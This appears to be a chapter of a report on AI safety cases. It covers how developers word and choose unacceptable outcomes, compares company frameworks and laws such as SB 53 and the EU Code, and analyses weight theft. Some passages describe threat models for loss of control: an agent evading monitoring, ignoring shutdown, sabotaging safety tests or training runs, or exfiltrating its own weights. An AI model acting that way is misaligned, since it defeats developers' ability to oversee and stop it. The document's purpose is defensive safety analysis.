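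Hazard analysis also requires a description of what people use the system for. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) criticises general-purpose AI safety cases for concentrating almost exclusively on large-scale dangers from model capabilities. It finds major gaps where companies build these models into safety-critical products. If a customer used the invented agent to dispatch a city's ambulances, an ordinary mistake might kill dozens of people, even with no theft, terrorism or AI rebellion involved.

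The developer can't analyse a product it has never seen, but it could prohibit such uses unless the customer writes a safety case for them. It could then list "a customer puts the agent in charge of safety-critical equipment without a safety case" as an unacceptable outcome. The Ministry of Defence guidance suggests that where one system depends on another, the author of a safety case can argue that the first is safe given a certain configuration of the second. The customer might use this approach to argue that dispatch is safe provided a person approves each decision.

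### The condition any list has to meet

However the developer arrives at its list, the same inequality connects it to the top claim. Call the outcomes U₁ to Uₙ, and let C be a catastrophe that the agent causes. Then:

P(C) ≤ [P(U₁) × P(C | U₁) + … + P(Uₙ) × P(C | Uₙ)] + P(C with no Uᵢ)

- P(C) is the chance of a catastrophe, which is what the decision-maker wants to know.
- P(Uᵢ) is the chance that a particular outcome happens during the deployment window. Most of the tests in a safety case are about this.
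- P(C | Uᵢ) is the chance of a catastrophe if that outcome does happen. It may be fairly low for stolen weights, since a thief might never use them, and much higher for a finished biological weapon.
- P(C with no Uᵢ) is the unlisted risk, the chance of a catastrophe that passes through none of the outcomes on the list.

C should include any catastrophe that follows from an event in the six-month window, even one that happens after the window closes. Someone could steal the weights in month five and use them to kill people in month nine. If C covered only harm within the window, a theft near the end of it would look almost harmless. The top claim for the invented release needs the same correction.

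The sign is "at most" because outcomes can overlap. If a thief takes the weights, removes the safeguards and builds a weapon that kills thousands, that one catastrophe enters the sum twice, under stolen weights and under weapons. If 10,000 repetitions of the six months contained three catastrophes that involved stolen weights and four that involved weapons, including two that involved both, the sum would come to seven when the true number was five. Overlap can't make the sum too low, whether or not the outcomes are independent, because every catastrophe that passes through a listed outcome is counted at least once. The estimates that go into the sum can still be too low.

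Clymer and colleagues give a rule that removes the double counting:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The chance that at least one of outcomes A and B happens is the chance of B plus the chance that A happens without B. To calculate it this way, the developer has to estimate how likely A is when B doesn't happen, and will rarely have good evidence for that. Adding the separate chances of A and B avoids this estimate and errs towards caution, so it seems the better default unless the overlap is large.

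The inequality also helps with deciding how early in a chain of events an outcome should come. Customers will ask the agent about pathogens every day, so no developer could promise that this won't happen, and it almost never leads to a catastrophe. Thousands of people dying of an engineered disease is already the catastrophe, and nobody can test for it. A useful outcome comes between the two, rare enough for a developer to rule out and early enough that somebody could still step in.

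A developer that doesn't want to estimate P(C | Uᵢ) can set it to 1, treating every outcome as a catastrophe. The inequality still holds, but the limit becomes much harder to meet for an outcome such as theft. The developer decides how much risk to allow each outcome in a later step.

Testing the listed outcomes does nothing to reduce the unlisted risk. Clymer and colleagues, citing Leveson, warn that safety arguments often omit important threat models and that evaluators may not notice. A short list can even look better than a long one. If the developer deletes an outcome, any catastrophe that could happen only through it becomes part of the unlisted risk. The actual danger stays the same, but the calculated total falls unless someone estimates the unlisted risk.

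### How to word an outcome

An outcome is specific enough when two people who know the same facts would agree on whether it had happened. The wording should settle five things.

- **Who or what acts.** G07 mentions "external actors", which lets employees through. If it doesn't matter who acts, the developer should write "anyone" and include the agent explicitly.
- **What happens.** This has to be an event, because an agent can be "deceptive" for months without anything taking place. Words such as "misuse" and "meaningful" need a definition, or at least an example on each side of the line.
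- **Where.** "Lab servers" seems clear until somebody asks whose servers they are. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the sale of Anthropic's Claude models through cloud companies that the weights run in ordinary Google, Amazon and Microsoft data centres. If a developer works this way, G02 is either false from the first day or depends on an unwritten decision that rented machines count. The developer should attach a list of approved sites.
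- **When.** The developer has to say whether the event must begin or end within the deployment window.
- **How anyone would know.** The developer should name the records or people that would reveal the event. If a theft would leave no trace, six months without a reported theft is very weak evidence that none happened.

Take the claim "the agent will not attack critical infrastructure". It sounds firm, but it leaves most of these questions open:

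| Element | What the vague version leaves open | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Does it count if a customer orders the attack? | Any copy of the agent, with or without a person's instructions |
| Event | Is looking for weaknesses an attack? | An action without the operator's permission that cuts off electricity or water to at least 10,000 homes for more than an hour |
| Place | Which infrastructure? | Any public electricity or water network, in any country |
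| Period | What if the damage comes later? | The agent takes the action during the six months, whenever the supply fails |
| Evidence | Who would find out? | The developer compares the agent's activity logs with failures that network operators report |

The repaired claim reads, "During the six months, no copy of the agent, with or without a person's instructions, will act without the operator's permission in a way that cuts off electricity or water to at least 10,000 homes for more than an hour, in any country." A sentence about the logs and operators' reports would go with it.

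This version also has limits. A stolen copy running on a thief's computer would leave no logs with the developer, so the check works only while the weights stay on the developer's systems. The claim would still hold if an agent took control of a power station without switching anything off. A stricter developer could instead define the event as unauthorised control of the equipment, which would come earlier than a shutdown and depend less on luck.

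### Whether anyone can write the list in advance

In an online discussion of the paper by Clymer and colleagues, a reader who had published on safety cases objected to stating in advance what evidence AI developers should provide. The reader argued that engineers identify the hazards of a particular system, usually through HAZOP or a similar method, and that different AI systems have different hazards. Clymer replied that some industries nevertheless have fairly detailed guidelines on how to analyse hazards and how regulators will assess a safety case. Clymer cited the UK's principles for nuclear facilities, but knew of nothing similar for advanced AI agents.

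The reader answered by distinguishing a technology in the abstract, such as nuclear fission or large language models, from a specific use of it, such as a power station or a customer service bot. As the reader understood it, people write safety cases only for specific uses, and the UK's nuclear principles fit this pattern because they are about facilities.

The objection is stronger against threat models than against outcomes. Nearly every developer of a closed, highly capable model will want to keep control of its weights and prevent anyone from building a biological weapon with the model's help, whatever its customers do. How these outcomes might happen depends much more on the release. The invented agent is a difficult case because it does almost anything a business customer wants, so it is closer to the abstract technology than to the power station. The developer could reasonably start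 with a standard list of outcomes if it then does a hazard analysis of its own release and adds to the list.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries without enough of the methods behind it. Supporters recommend safety cases for AI because they have worked for nuclear plants and aircraft. That is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt the techniques that made them work, which include managing risk from the first design onwards, as in the paper's aerospace example. Without that, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway.

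They also question who decides what belongs on the list. Their example is goal misspecification, where a system pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars of damage, when somebody could reasonably foresee deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. Separating outcomes from their causes answers part of this. A misspecified goal is a cause, so it belongs in a threat model however much harm follows, and the threshold applies only to the final harm. But somebody still has to choose the outcomes and the threshold, and who does so matters more if a regulator will judge the result.

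The worked case from Feakins and colleagues begins with the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It takes two of many possible hazards, deceptive alignment and CBRN capabilities, and argues that the developer has controlled each one during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also go through the CBRN risk step by step:

1. The training data contains relevant material, and there is too much data to remove all of it.
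2. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback. This works imperfectly, so more protection may be necessary.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. Some risk remains. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

Feakins and colleagues point out that human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic (more inclined to tell people what they want to hear), and the risk owner has to accept this risk too. Safeguards can create new hazards, which is a good reason to repeat the hazard analysis after adding a safeguard.

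The case is useful for organising safeguards, but much less useful for deriving a list of hazards. Its two hazards are illustrations, with no hazard analysis to explain why a developer would arrive at them. The diagram's CBRN branch refers to hazardous "output", which is at least an event, but deceptive alignment is a property of the model. A developer could replace it with an event such as "a copy of the agent switches off or evades the monitoring software during the six months", which engineers can try to provoke in a test.

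Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidelines for safety cases into hard standards where they can, because clear requirements are more objective. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to change along with the system. A list of outcomes can accommodate both views. A regulator could require a few outcomes in every safety case and let the developer add the rest. This requirement would keep developers from leaving out the outcomes they find hardest to rule out.

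Feakins and colleagues recommend tracking those additions in a hazard log, a running record of hazards that an organisation can link to the actions it assigns for each. The developer of the invented release could put all 200 entries from its search into one, including those it set aside and its reasons. If it had dismissed the ambulance scenario because none of its customers ran an emergency service, it would need to reopen that entry as soon as such a customer signed up.

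## Choosing which threat models the case must address

The developer of the invented release has 200 entries in its hazard log and must decide which ones its safety case will address. Addressing one outcome properly takes months of expert work, but every outcome the developer leaves out adds to the unlisted risk. The developer can start from the lists of outcomes that AI companies and lawmakers have already drawn up.

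### What the current lists cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a policy on the most serious risks from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still used it to classify a new model in *Path to Astra* two weeks later, on 1 September 2026.

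Two of these companies also publish a separate document to satisfy the law. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. When it published this framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said its older policy remained the foundation of its approach.

In the table, "loss of control" includes sabotage by an AI system. "AI research" means AI systems speeding up or taking over the development of more capable AI.

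| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological only | No | Yes, as sabotage | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological only | Yes | Not tracked | No, since 2025 | Yes |
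| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly exploratory | Yes, exploratory | As a source of loss of control |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of loss of control |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only danger that all seven documents cover in full. The cyberattack column leaves out a large difference between OpenAI's category and SB 53. If a criminal directs the agent step by step through an attack on a hospital, OpenAI's category covers it, because the category includes help that lowers the barriers for malicious actors. SB 53 probably doesn't, since the criminal is overseeing the attack. A developer that copied the law's list could miss the kind of cybercrime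 people already commit.

All three companies include AI research in their own policies, but neither SB 53 nor the EU Code makes it a category. Manipulation is one of the EU's four categories, yet only Google includes it in its own policy. None of the documents lists the theft of model weights as a risk in its own right, and none includes an ordinary mistake by a model that dispatches a customer's ambulances.

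### How a risk gets onto a list or off it

OpenAI publishes the test it uses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger meets all five criteria. In plain terms, they are:

- Plausible: there is a believable route from the capability to the harm.
- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to making the harm possible.
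- Severe: the harm reaches the policy's threshold, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: people could not already do the same thing without advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm comes at once, or nobody can undo it.

Each criterion is reasonable, but a danger that fails any one of them is excluded. If each criterion wrongly excluded one serious risk in five, and the mistakes were independent, only about a third of serious risks would remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The criteria overlap in practice, so the loss would probably be smaller. The ambulance accident, for example, fails the severity criterion because sixty deaths are too few, and it is arguably not net new because dispatch software could fail before AI.

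Persuasion is the best-documented case of a risk being dropped from a company's list. Maynard describes it in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026), a preprint that compares the documents of four AI companies. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and autonomy, and graded it from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 version on the grounds that such risks did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. The company said it would handle them through its usage policies and misuse investigations.

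Persuasion failed the test because a campaign of false articles before an election does its damage over months, few deaths can be traced to it, and people ran such campaigns long before AI. Zvi nevertheless objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. In May 2026, much of the category returned as "harmful manipulation" in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown by then. But the law had changed, and it now partly determined which risks went on the list.

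The EU Code works differently. A company that signs it always has to assess the four named risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on research, past incidents and what it knows about similar models.
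2. It examines the features of each risk, such as how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could set it off.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, and then assesses those in the same way as the four.

The Code counts speed and irreversibility towards listing a risk, whereas OpenAI's own test requires at least one of them. A slow harm can therefore get onto the EU list. The Code's weakness is that the company searches for risks itself. OpenAI describes a broad process that draws on academics, industry bodies and governments, but its list contains only the four risks the Code already required. Those four may be the right ones, or nobody may have had much reason to find a fifth.

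A developer can also drop a risk from its list because models have become too capable for the test to be useful. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 it downgraded this to a checkpoint, explaining that it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threats were. The 2026 rewrite of its policy dropped cyber operations, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic dropped cyber because its models would pass every test, and points out that cyber remained a core test at OpenAI and Google. This is a guess about motive, but dropping a risk for that reason would be bad. If a model can do everything in the test, the developer has more reason to keep the risk on its list and needs a better argument about safeguards.

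Anthropic handled an earlier omission better. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards and explained why. Its main worry about weapons was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. Readers can dispute that reasoning because Anthropic stated it. The developer of the hypothetical release should give a similar reason for every entry it leaves out.

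### A few deep arguments or many thin ones

Anthropic prefers a short list, so that its policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it leaves other legal duties to separate documents. A short list also makes better use of specialists on biological weapons, who are scarce. A team that has to cover twenty outcomes may end up offering brief reassurance about each one instead of careful analysis.

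The arithmetic from the previous section supports this up to a point. Suppose the developer has 40 months of expert work available and must show a total risk below 0.1%. If it spends ten months on each of four outcomes, it might be able to show that each has a chance below 0.01%, for a total below 0.04%. If it spends two months on each of twenty outcomes, it might only be able to show that each is below 0.05%. That bounds the total at 1%, ten times the limit, even though the agent is no more dangerous.

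But the first case passes only because it leaves out the other sixteen outcomes. An evaluator who approves it accepts, without seeing an argument, that the combined probability of those sixteen is below the remaining 0.06%.

The developer can give the main outcomes a full argument and the rest a short one. A short argument is often enough when the outcome is unlikely or when one safeguard blocks several routes to harm. For example, preventing customers from getting the agent to run code outside a sealed workspace limits a dozen kinds of attack. The developer still has to include the risk estimates from the short arguments in the total. If one of those estimates is too large, that outcome needs a full argument.

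### Enabling outcomes or final harms

An enabling outcome, such as the loss of the weights, makes harm possible but isn't harmful in itself. With a list of final harms, the claim would instead be that no attack involving the agent will kill more than 50 people.

The public cares about final harms, such as deaths, and the developer can list them without guessing how they would come about. But the developer controls little of what happens between its own servers and those harms. Enabling outcomes, such as the theft of model weights, are closer to things the developer can test and stop. They also cover harms nobody has thought of, since stolen weights could be used for purposes the developer never considered. However, the developer may spend millions to prevent a theft that would have harmed nobody.

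For some dangers, the case can hardly avoid listing an event that comes before the final harm. Anthropic worries that AI systems could carry out sabotage which leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe." For example, an agent that helps to train its successor might plant a flaw that matters three years later. No final harm would occur within the six-month window or soon after it, so a list of only final harms would give the developer nothing to test. Engineers can try to provoke and detect the sabotage itself.

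AI research is the hardest threat to classify. Anthropic includes it partly because rapid progress in AI could bring on all the other threats very quickly, and Google calls it a cross-cutting risk factor. Both define it by what models can do or how fast the field is moving, neither of which is an event. A developer could replace it with a specific event, such as "the agent starts a large training run that no authorised person approved".

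Google addresses weight theft by recommending a security level for each dangerous capability, rather than listing theft as a risk. It recommends stronger protection for a model that can automate AI research than for one that helps with cyberattacks. This makes sense for a company deciding how much to spend on security. In a safety case, however, it would split the question of theft across several branches, and readers would have to combine them to judge whether the weights were safe.

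### Measurable or merely important

Listing a risk that nobody can measure may do little good. A developer could claim that "the agent will not weaken democracy", and no result would ever count against the claim. Or an evaluator could take the claim seriously and block every release, because no developer could show that it was true.

Leaving such risks out is worse, because the list then drifts towards whatever people know how to test. Anthropic considers automated research dangerous in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It says this is partly because AI systems are likely to be strongest in that field and partly because the field is easier to assess.

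In the same policy, Anthropic also keeps a risk that it struggles to measure. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been hard to apply. One difficulty was deciding whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress while other causes slowed it by as much. Anthropic decided that it would not. Whether or not that was right, people can now criticise the definition, which they could not do if Anthropic had waited for a perfect one.

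OpenAI says that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It adds that a weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. These are separate reasons for giving nuclear weapons less attention. The need for fissile material makes the outcome less likely, while secrecy only makes it harder for the developer to find out how likely it is. A government laboratory could help the developer find out.

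How easily an outcome can be measured should therefore affect how the developer argues about it more than whether it appears on the list. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better response to influence operations than tests beforehand. A developer can argue this way in a safety case if it states what the monitoring would detect, how soon, and what it would then do. If the developer can't answer these questions either, it should say openly that the case excludes the risk and narrow its top claim to match.

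### One list for everyone or one for each system

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require every frontier developer to test for the same four catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency for the results. The risks are biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* justifies including cyberattack by pointing out that models can now find critical software flaws on a large scale, which raises the stakes for hospitals and the energy grid. The proposal would therefore require all frontier developers to test for cyberattack risks, a category that Anthropic's own voluntary policy leaves out.

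A common list of threats lets the public compare companies and prevents a developer from leaving out the outcome most awkward for it. Without one, companies agree less than one might expect on which threats to cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the threats that twelve developers covered in December 2025. Eleven named biological or chemical weapons, six named AI research, and only two named manipulation.

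Some of these differences have good reasons. Cohere's list includes malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code. NVIDIA says its categories depend on a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy. A small model that sorts job applications is unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen, but it could discriminate against thousands of people. A fixed list would require the model's developer to write about pathogens and might leave out discrimination.

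Fixed lists also become outdated. If lawmakers had copied OpenAI's categories in 2023, they would have required companies to address persuasion, but might not have required them to address automated AI research. The EU Code avoids most of this problem by requiring companies to address four risks and search for others. Someone outside the company should read the list of risks it considered and rejected, because otherwise the search could be a formality.

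### A public list or a partly confidential one

Developers can nearly always publish the outcomes a safety case must rule out, but they sometimes can't publish the details of the threat models. An attacker learns nothing from the statement "nobody will make a biological weapon with the agent's help". But knowing which step in the process defeats most beginners, and how much the agent helps with that step, could save a group months of failure.

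A safety case could borrow Anthropic's rules for redacting its Risk Reports. Anthropic may withhold material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because publishing it could help someone cause harm. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the whole report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance did too, but they now get a version with few redactions. Anthropic plans to share with policymakers its findings on the most specific routes to new chemical and biological weapons.

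Withholding details also makes weak arguments harder to detect. Readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains dangerous instructions or an embarrassing test result, and the company that chooses the redactions also wants the release to go ahead. To address this, Anthropic's policy provides for an outside reviewer who reads the redacted parts and comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified. The policy requires this review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Otherwise, Anthropic or the trust that oversees it decides whether to have a review.

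The developer of the hypothetical release could number its outcomes and threat models and publish every number, with a note such as "threat model 2c withheld; an outside biologist has read it", so that readers know how much is missing. Withholding an entire outcome should be a last resort, because nobody outside the company could notice if the argument about that outcome failed.

### The complaint that the lists are too narrow

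In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues propose an alternative to safety cases that concentrate on large-scale dangers. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case combines the social and technical sides of the system in a single argument. A grounded case follows established safety engineering practice, including close attention to where people will use the system. A BIG safety case would still cover dangerous new capabilities, but as one part of the argument.

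Maynard starts from the companies' own documents and finds four filters that determine which risks a company puts on its list: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Only the first two are among OpenAI's published criteria, and no company would want to publish competitive cost as a reason. Maynard calls the excluded risks "orphan risks" and the gap between a company's list and the regulators' list the "safety differential".

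Maynard's evidence rules out ignorance as the explanation when the same company describes manipulation carefully for a regulator but omits it from its own policy. It is weaker on whether the omission matters, since comparing documents can't show how much harm an omitted risk would do. Maynard developed the paper from a draft by Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the companies he compares. He says he then spent three days rewriting it himself.

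The companies can reply that a short list isn't their whole safety effort. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on effects on society deal with other concerns, and OpenAI said much the same about persuasion. Maynard answers that such work is discretionary. It has no published thresholds, no promised response, and no dated public record of how the company's thinking has changed. An outsider can see when a company removes an item from a published framework, but may never learn that an internal team has stopped studying a risk.

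A second reply is that covering every harm in one safety case would make the most serious ones harder to see. A case that gave equal space to pandemics, privacy and biased hiring would be hard to review, and the team that understands pathogens has little to contribute on hiring.

Much of this dispute depends on how broad the top claim is. If the developer claims that the agent is safe to deploy, Habli and colleagues are right that the case has to cover ordinary accidents and unfair treatment as well. If the developer claims only that the agent won't cause a catastrophe, the case can leave out biased hiring but still has to cover the ambulance accident, which could kill more than 50 people. A developer that argues only for the narrower claim but advertises the agent as safe has misled its customers.

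### The complaint that the lists dwell on extraordinary scenarios

Other critics think the debate on AI safety concentrates on far-fetched ways for AI to wipe out humanity, at the expense of plausible catastrophes. Two of them made this argument in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, disclaiming any expertise in AI and drawing on long experience of arguments about nuclear power and the climate. They cite a 2025 study of human extinction in which RAND set nuclear war aside because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, though such a war might kill billions. RAND did consider it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. A safety case that used extinction as its test would therefore address the greenhouse gas scenario but leave out nuclear war.

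In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that preparing would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Even after COVID, governments provided only a fraction of that money. They think cybersecurity is worse off because its experts have no tradition of modelling catastrophic failures. But they believe that warnings about human extinction, though sincere, are mistaken and harm efforts to prevent catastrophes. AI agents breaking into outside systems in the summer of 2026 made a few headlines, but press coverage was vastly greater when a researcher called Coxon then resigned and predicted extinction.

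This may well be a fair criticism of the public debate, but it applies less to the lists in the table, none of which has an entry for extinction. SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 casualties. The essay in Breakthrough Journal counts biological weapons among the familiar dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor take both biological risk and cyberattacks seriously. The criticism applies most to Anthropic, whose policy gives "existential threats" as an example of the risks it covers and has no category for cyberattack. Nothing shows that including existential threats led Anthropic to leave out cyberattack, but the critics fear this kind of trade-off.

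They disagree with the list-makers most clearly over loss of control. The essay in Breakthrough Journal finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what people want from it) in any commercial model with reasonable safeguards. It argues that every prominent incident involved developers deliberately pushing models to their limits. It also calls the concept incoherent, since people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website.

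A list of outcomes can avoid the second objection. Whether "a copy of the agent enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission" has happened doesn't depend on what the agent "wanted" or whether anyone calls it misaligned. On the first objection, the essay reports that agents hacked into outside databases during a test. The fact that it was a test made no difference to the owners of those databases. A developer that uses its agent internally, as in the invented release, has to include its own offices in the case. A clean record in commercial products would also be weak evidence about a rare event.

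Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument that is harder to answer. They see AI as amplifying existing risks, and they object to treating its effect on biological risk as an alignment problem. Better vaccines and faster detection of new diseases would make a weapon built with the agent's help less likely to cause a catastrophe. These measures would reduce P(C | Uᵢ) in the inequality from the previous section. A developer usually can't influence that probability, and governments could do more than any developer to improve pandemic preparedness. A safety case can't make up for poor preparedness, but it can state what level of preparedness its argument depends on.

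### A list for the invented release

For the six-month release, the developer could argue six outcomes in full. Their exact wording comes later.

| Outcome | Why the developer includes it |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's weights leaves the approved servers without authorisation | The developer could no longer withdraw the agent, and a thief could remove its safeguards. |
| Someone makes a chemical, biological or radiological weapon with the agent's material help | One attack could exceed the harm threshold, and business customers can ask the agent for help with research. |
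| The agent, with or without a person's instructions, carries out a cyberattack that cuts off essential services | Customers pay for an agent that writes code, and an attack needs the same skill. SB 53's narrower wording would miss attacks that a person directs. |
| A copy of the agent secretly tampers with the developer's safety tests, monitoring or training runs | Some copies will do AI research inside the company, and the damage could outlast the release. |
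| Copies of the agent evade monitoring, or keep working after the developer's rules call for a shutdown | The developer relies on being able to see what the agent is doing and stop it. |
| A customer puts the agent in charge of safety-critical equipment without a safety case | An ordinary mistake could kill more than 50 people, and none of the seven documents covers it. |

The argument about nuclear weapons can be short because the agent's advice is of little use without fissile material, and the developer can ask government specialists to check the parts it isn't allowed to study. Radiological devices don't require fissile material, so the developer can't dismiss them on the same grounds. The developer groups them with chemical and biological weapons, where the same refusals and customer checks apply.

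The developer leaves out manipulation because a coding and research agent sold to businesses under contract is a poor tool for reaching millions of voters, and because the developer knows of no plausible way a single influence campaign could cause 50 deaths within the terms of its definition. It should still answer Maynard's objection by publishing how many influence campaigns it finds among its customers and committing to reopen the decision if it finds one that reached, say, 100,000 people. It should also reopen the decision before offering the agent to the general public.

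The list also excludes faster AI progress in general, because six months of one agent's research has no measurable effect on it that the developer could make an argument about. The specific events that would worry an evaluator, such as an unapproved training run, count as tampering.

The case also leaves out slow damage to society. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots that draw readers away from news sites and speed the decline of journalism. The invented agent may contribute a little to such changes, but there is no single incident for the developer to rule out. The published case should list these changes, biased decisions and breaches of privacy as harms it doesn't address.

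## Weight exfiltration as an unacceptable outcome

The first of the six outcomes on the developer's list is a copy of the agent's weights leaving the approved servers without authorisation. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they hold most of its value. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why someone would steal them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

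### Why so much depends on one file

Almost every other safeguard in the invented release works only while the weights stay where they are. The classifier checks only answers that pass through the developer's software. The logs record only copies on the developer's machines, and the order to suspend the agent reaches only those copies. A thief could run the agent without these safeguards and retrain it until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. The developer's argument that nobody will make a weapon with the agent's help would then fail, because it relies on refusals and customer checks.

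The outcome is also easier to define than most, and the size of the weights helps with monitoring it. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, which RAND thought would make copying easier to notice and prevent. If the invented agent's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the developer caps all outgoing data at 5 gigabytes a day, a full copy would take 200 days to leave over the network, longer than the deployment window. The developer would want some margin, since a smaller and slightly worse copy might still be dangerous. The cap also wouldn't prevent someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights.

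However, a theft can be a definite event and still go unnoticed. RAND reports that most advanced groups that break into computer systems stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He offers no evidence, but nobody outside the companies could easily prove him wrong.

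RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, which the developer of the hypothetical release doesn't plan to do.

### Who might remove the weights, and who has to show they can't

In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the developer deals with human thieves in step three and with its own AI systems in the later steps. Step three alone requires several kinds of evidence.

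The security team has to show that none of the groups it expects to face from outside the company could steal the weights, and an outside team should check this by trying to break in. One such test covers only some of the possible attacks. RAND identified 38 kinds and warned that strong protection against one category does not protect a company from the others. Attackers also differ enormously in ability. In a press release for the study, RAND (2024) described an attack in which an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of success and the most capable state more than 80%. The developer therefore has to specify which thieves its claim covers.

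The safety case also has to account for the number of attackers. If 20 criminal groups each have a 1% chance of succeeding during the window, and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. No company can determine a foreign intelligence service's capabilities on its own, so the government would have to supply part of the evidence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has argued that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

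Employees are already inside the developer's defences, and RAND's experts, who disagreed about many other threats, generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. The developer has to show how many people can copy the weights, that none of them can do it alone, and that somebody reviews what they do. The security team can supply the records, but someone who doesn't report to the engineers under review should check them. Most people who work with a model only need its answers, so RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, authorising fewer people to access them, and making the software that handles them harder to copy from. In 2024 it found that companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, though all were feasible within a year.

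AI tools make evidence about human thieves outdated. RAND's estimates describe what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, and a small criminal group with a capable coding agent may now manage what once took a much larger team. The outside team should therefore use the best AI models a thief could buy, including those of competitors. The developer's own testers have to find out whether the invented agent would help a thief. They could ask skilled people to attack a replica of the company's network, half with the agent and half without, and compare how far each group gets.

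The agent might also exfiltrate weights itself, and the people who test it have to supply most of the evidence about this risk. Defences against outsiders do little to stop software that already has authorised access inside the system. Copies of the agent that do AI research might also have access to the weights of other models, such as an old model with weak safeguards or a new one that nobody has tested. Losing either model's weights could be worse than losing the agent's own.

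The testers could argue that the agent lacks the ability to exfiltrate the weights. Clymer and colleagues would then want to see it fail the test tasks even after being trained on them, because failure without that training might only show that the agent hadn't tried properly. This argument would be hard to make for an agent whose job is writing code. The testers could instead argue that the developer's controls would stop the agent. They would then have to assume that some copies will try their best to get the weights out, and a red team would have to look for the best plan on the agent's behalf. Arguing that the agent would never want to exfiltrate the weights is riskier, because the evidence comes from situations in which it may have had no real opportunity to do so.

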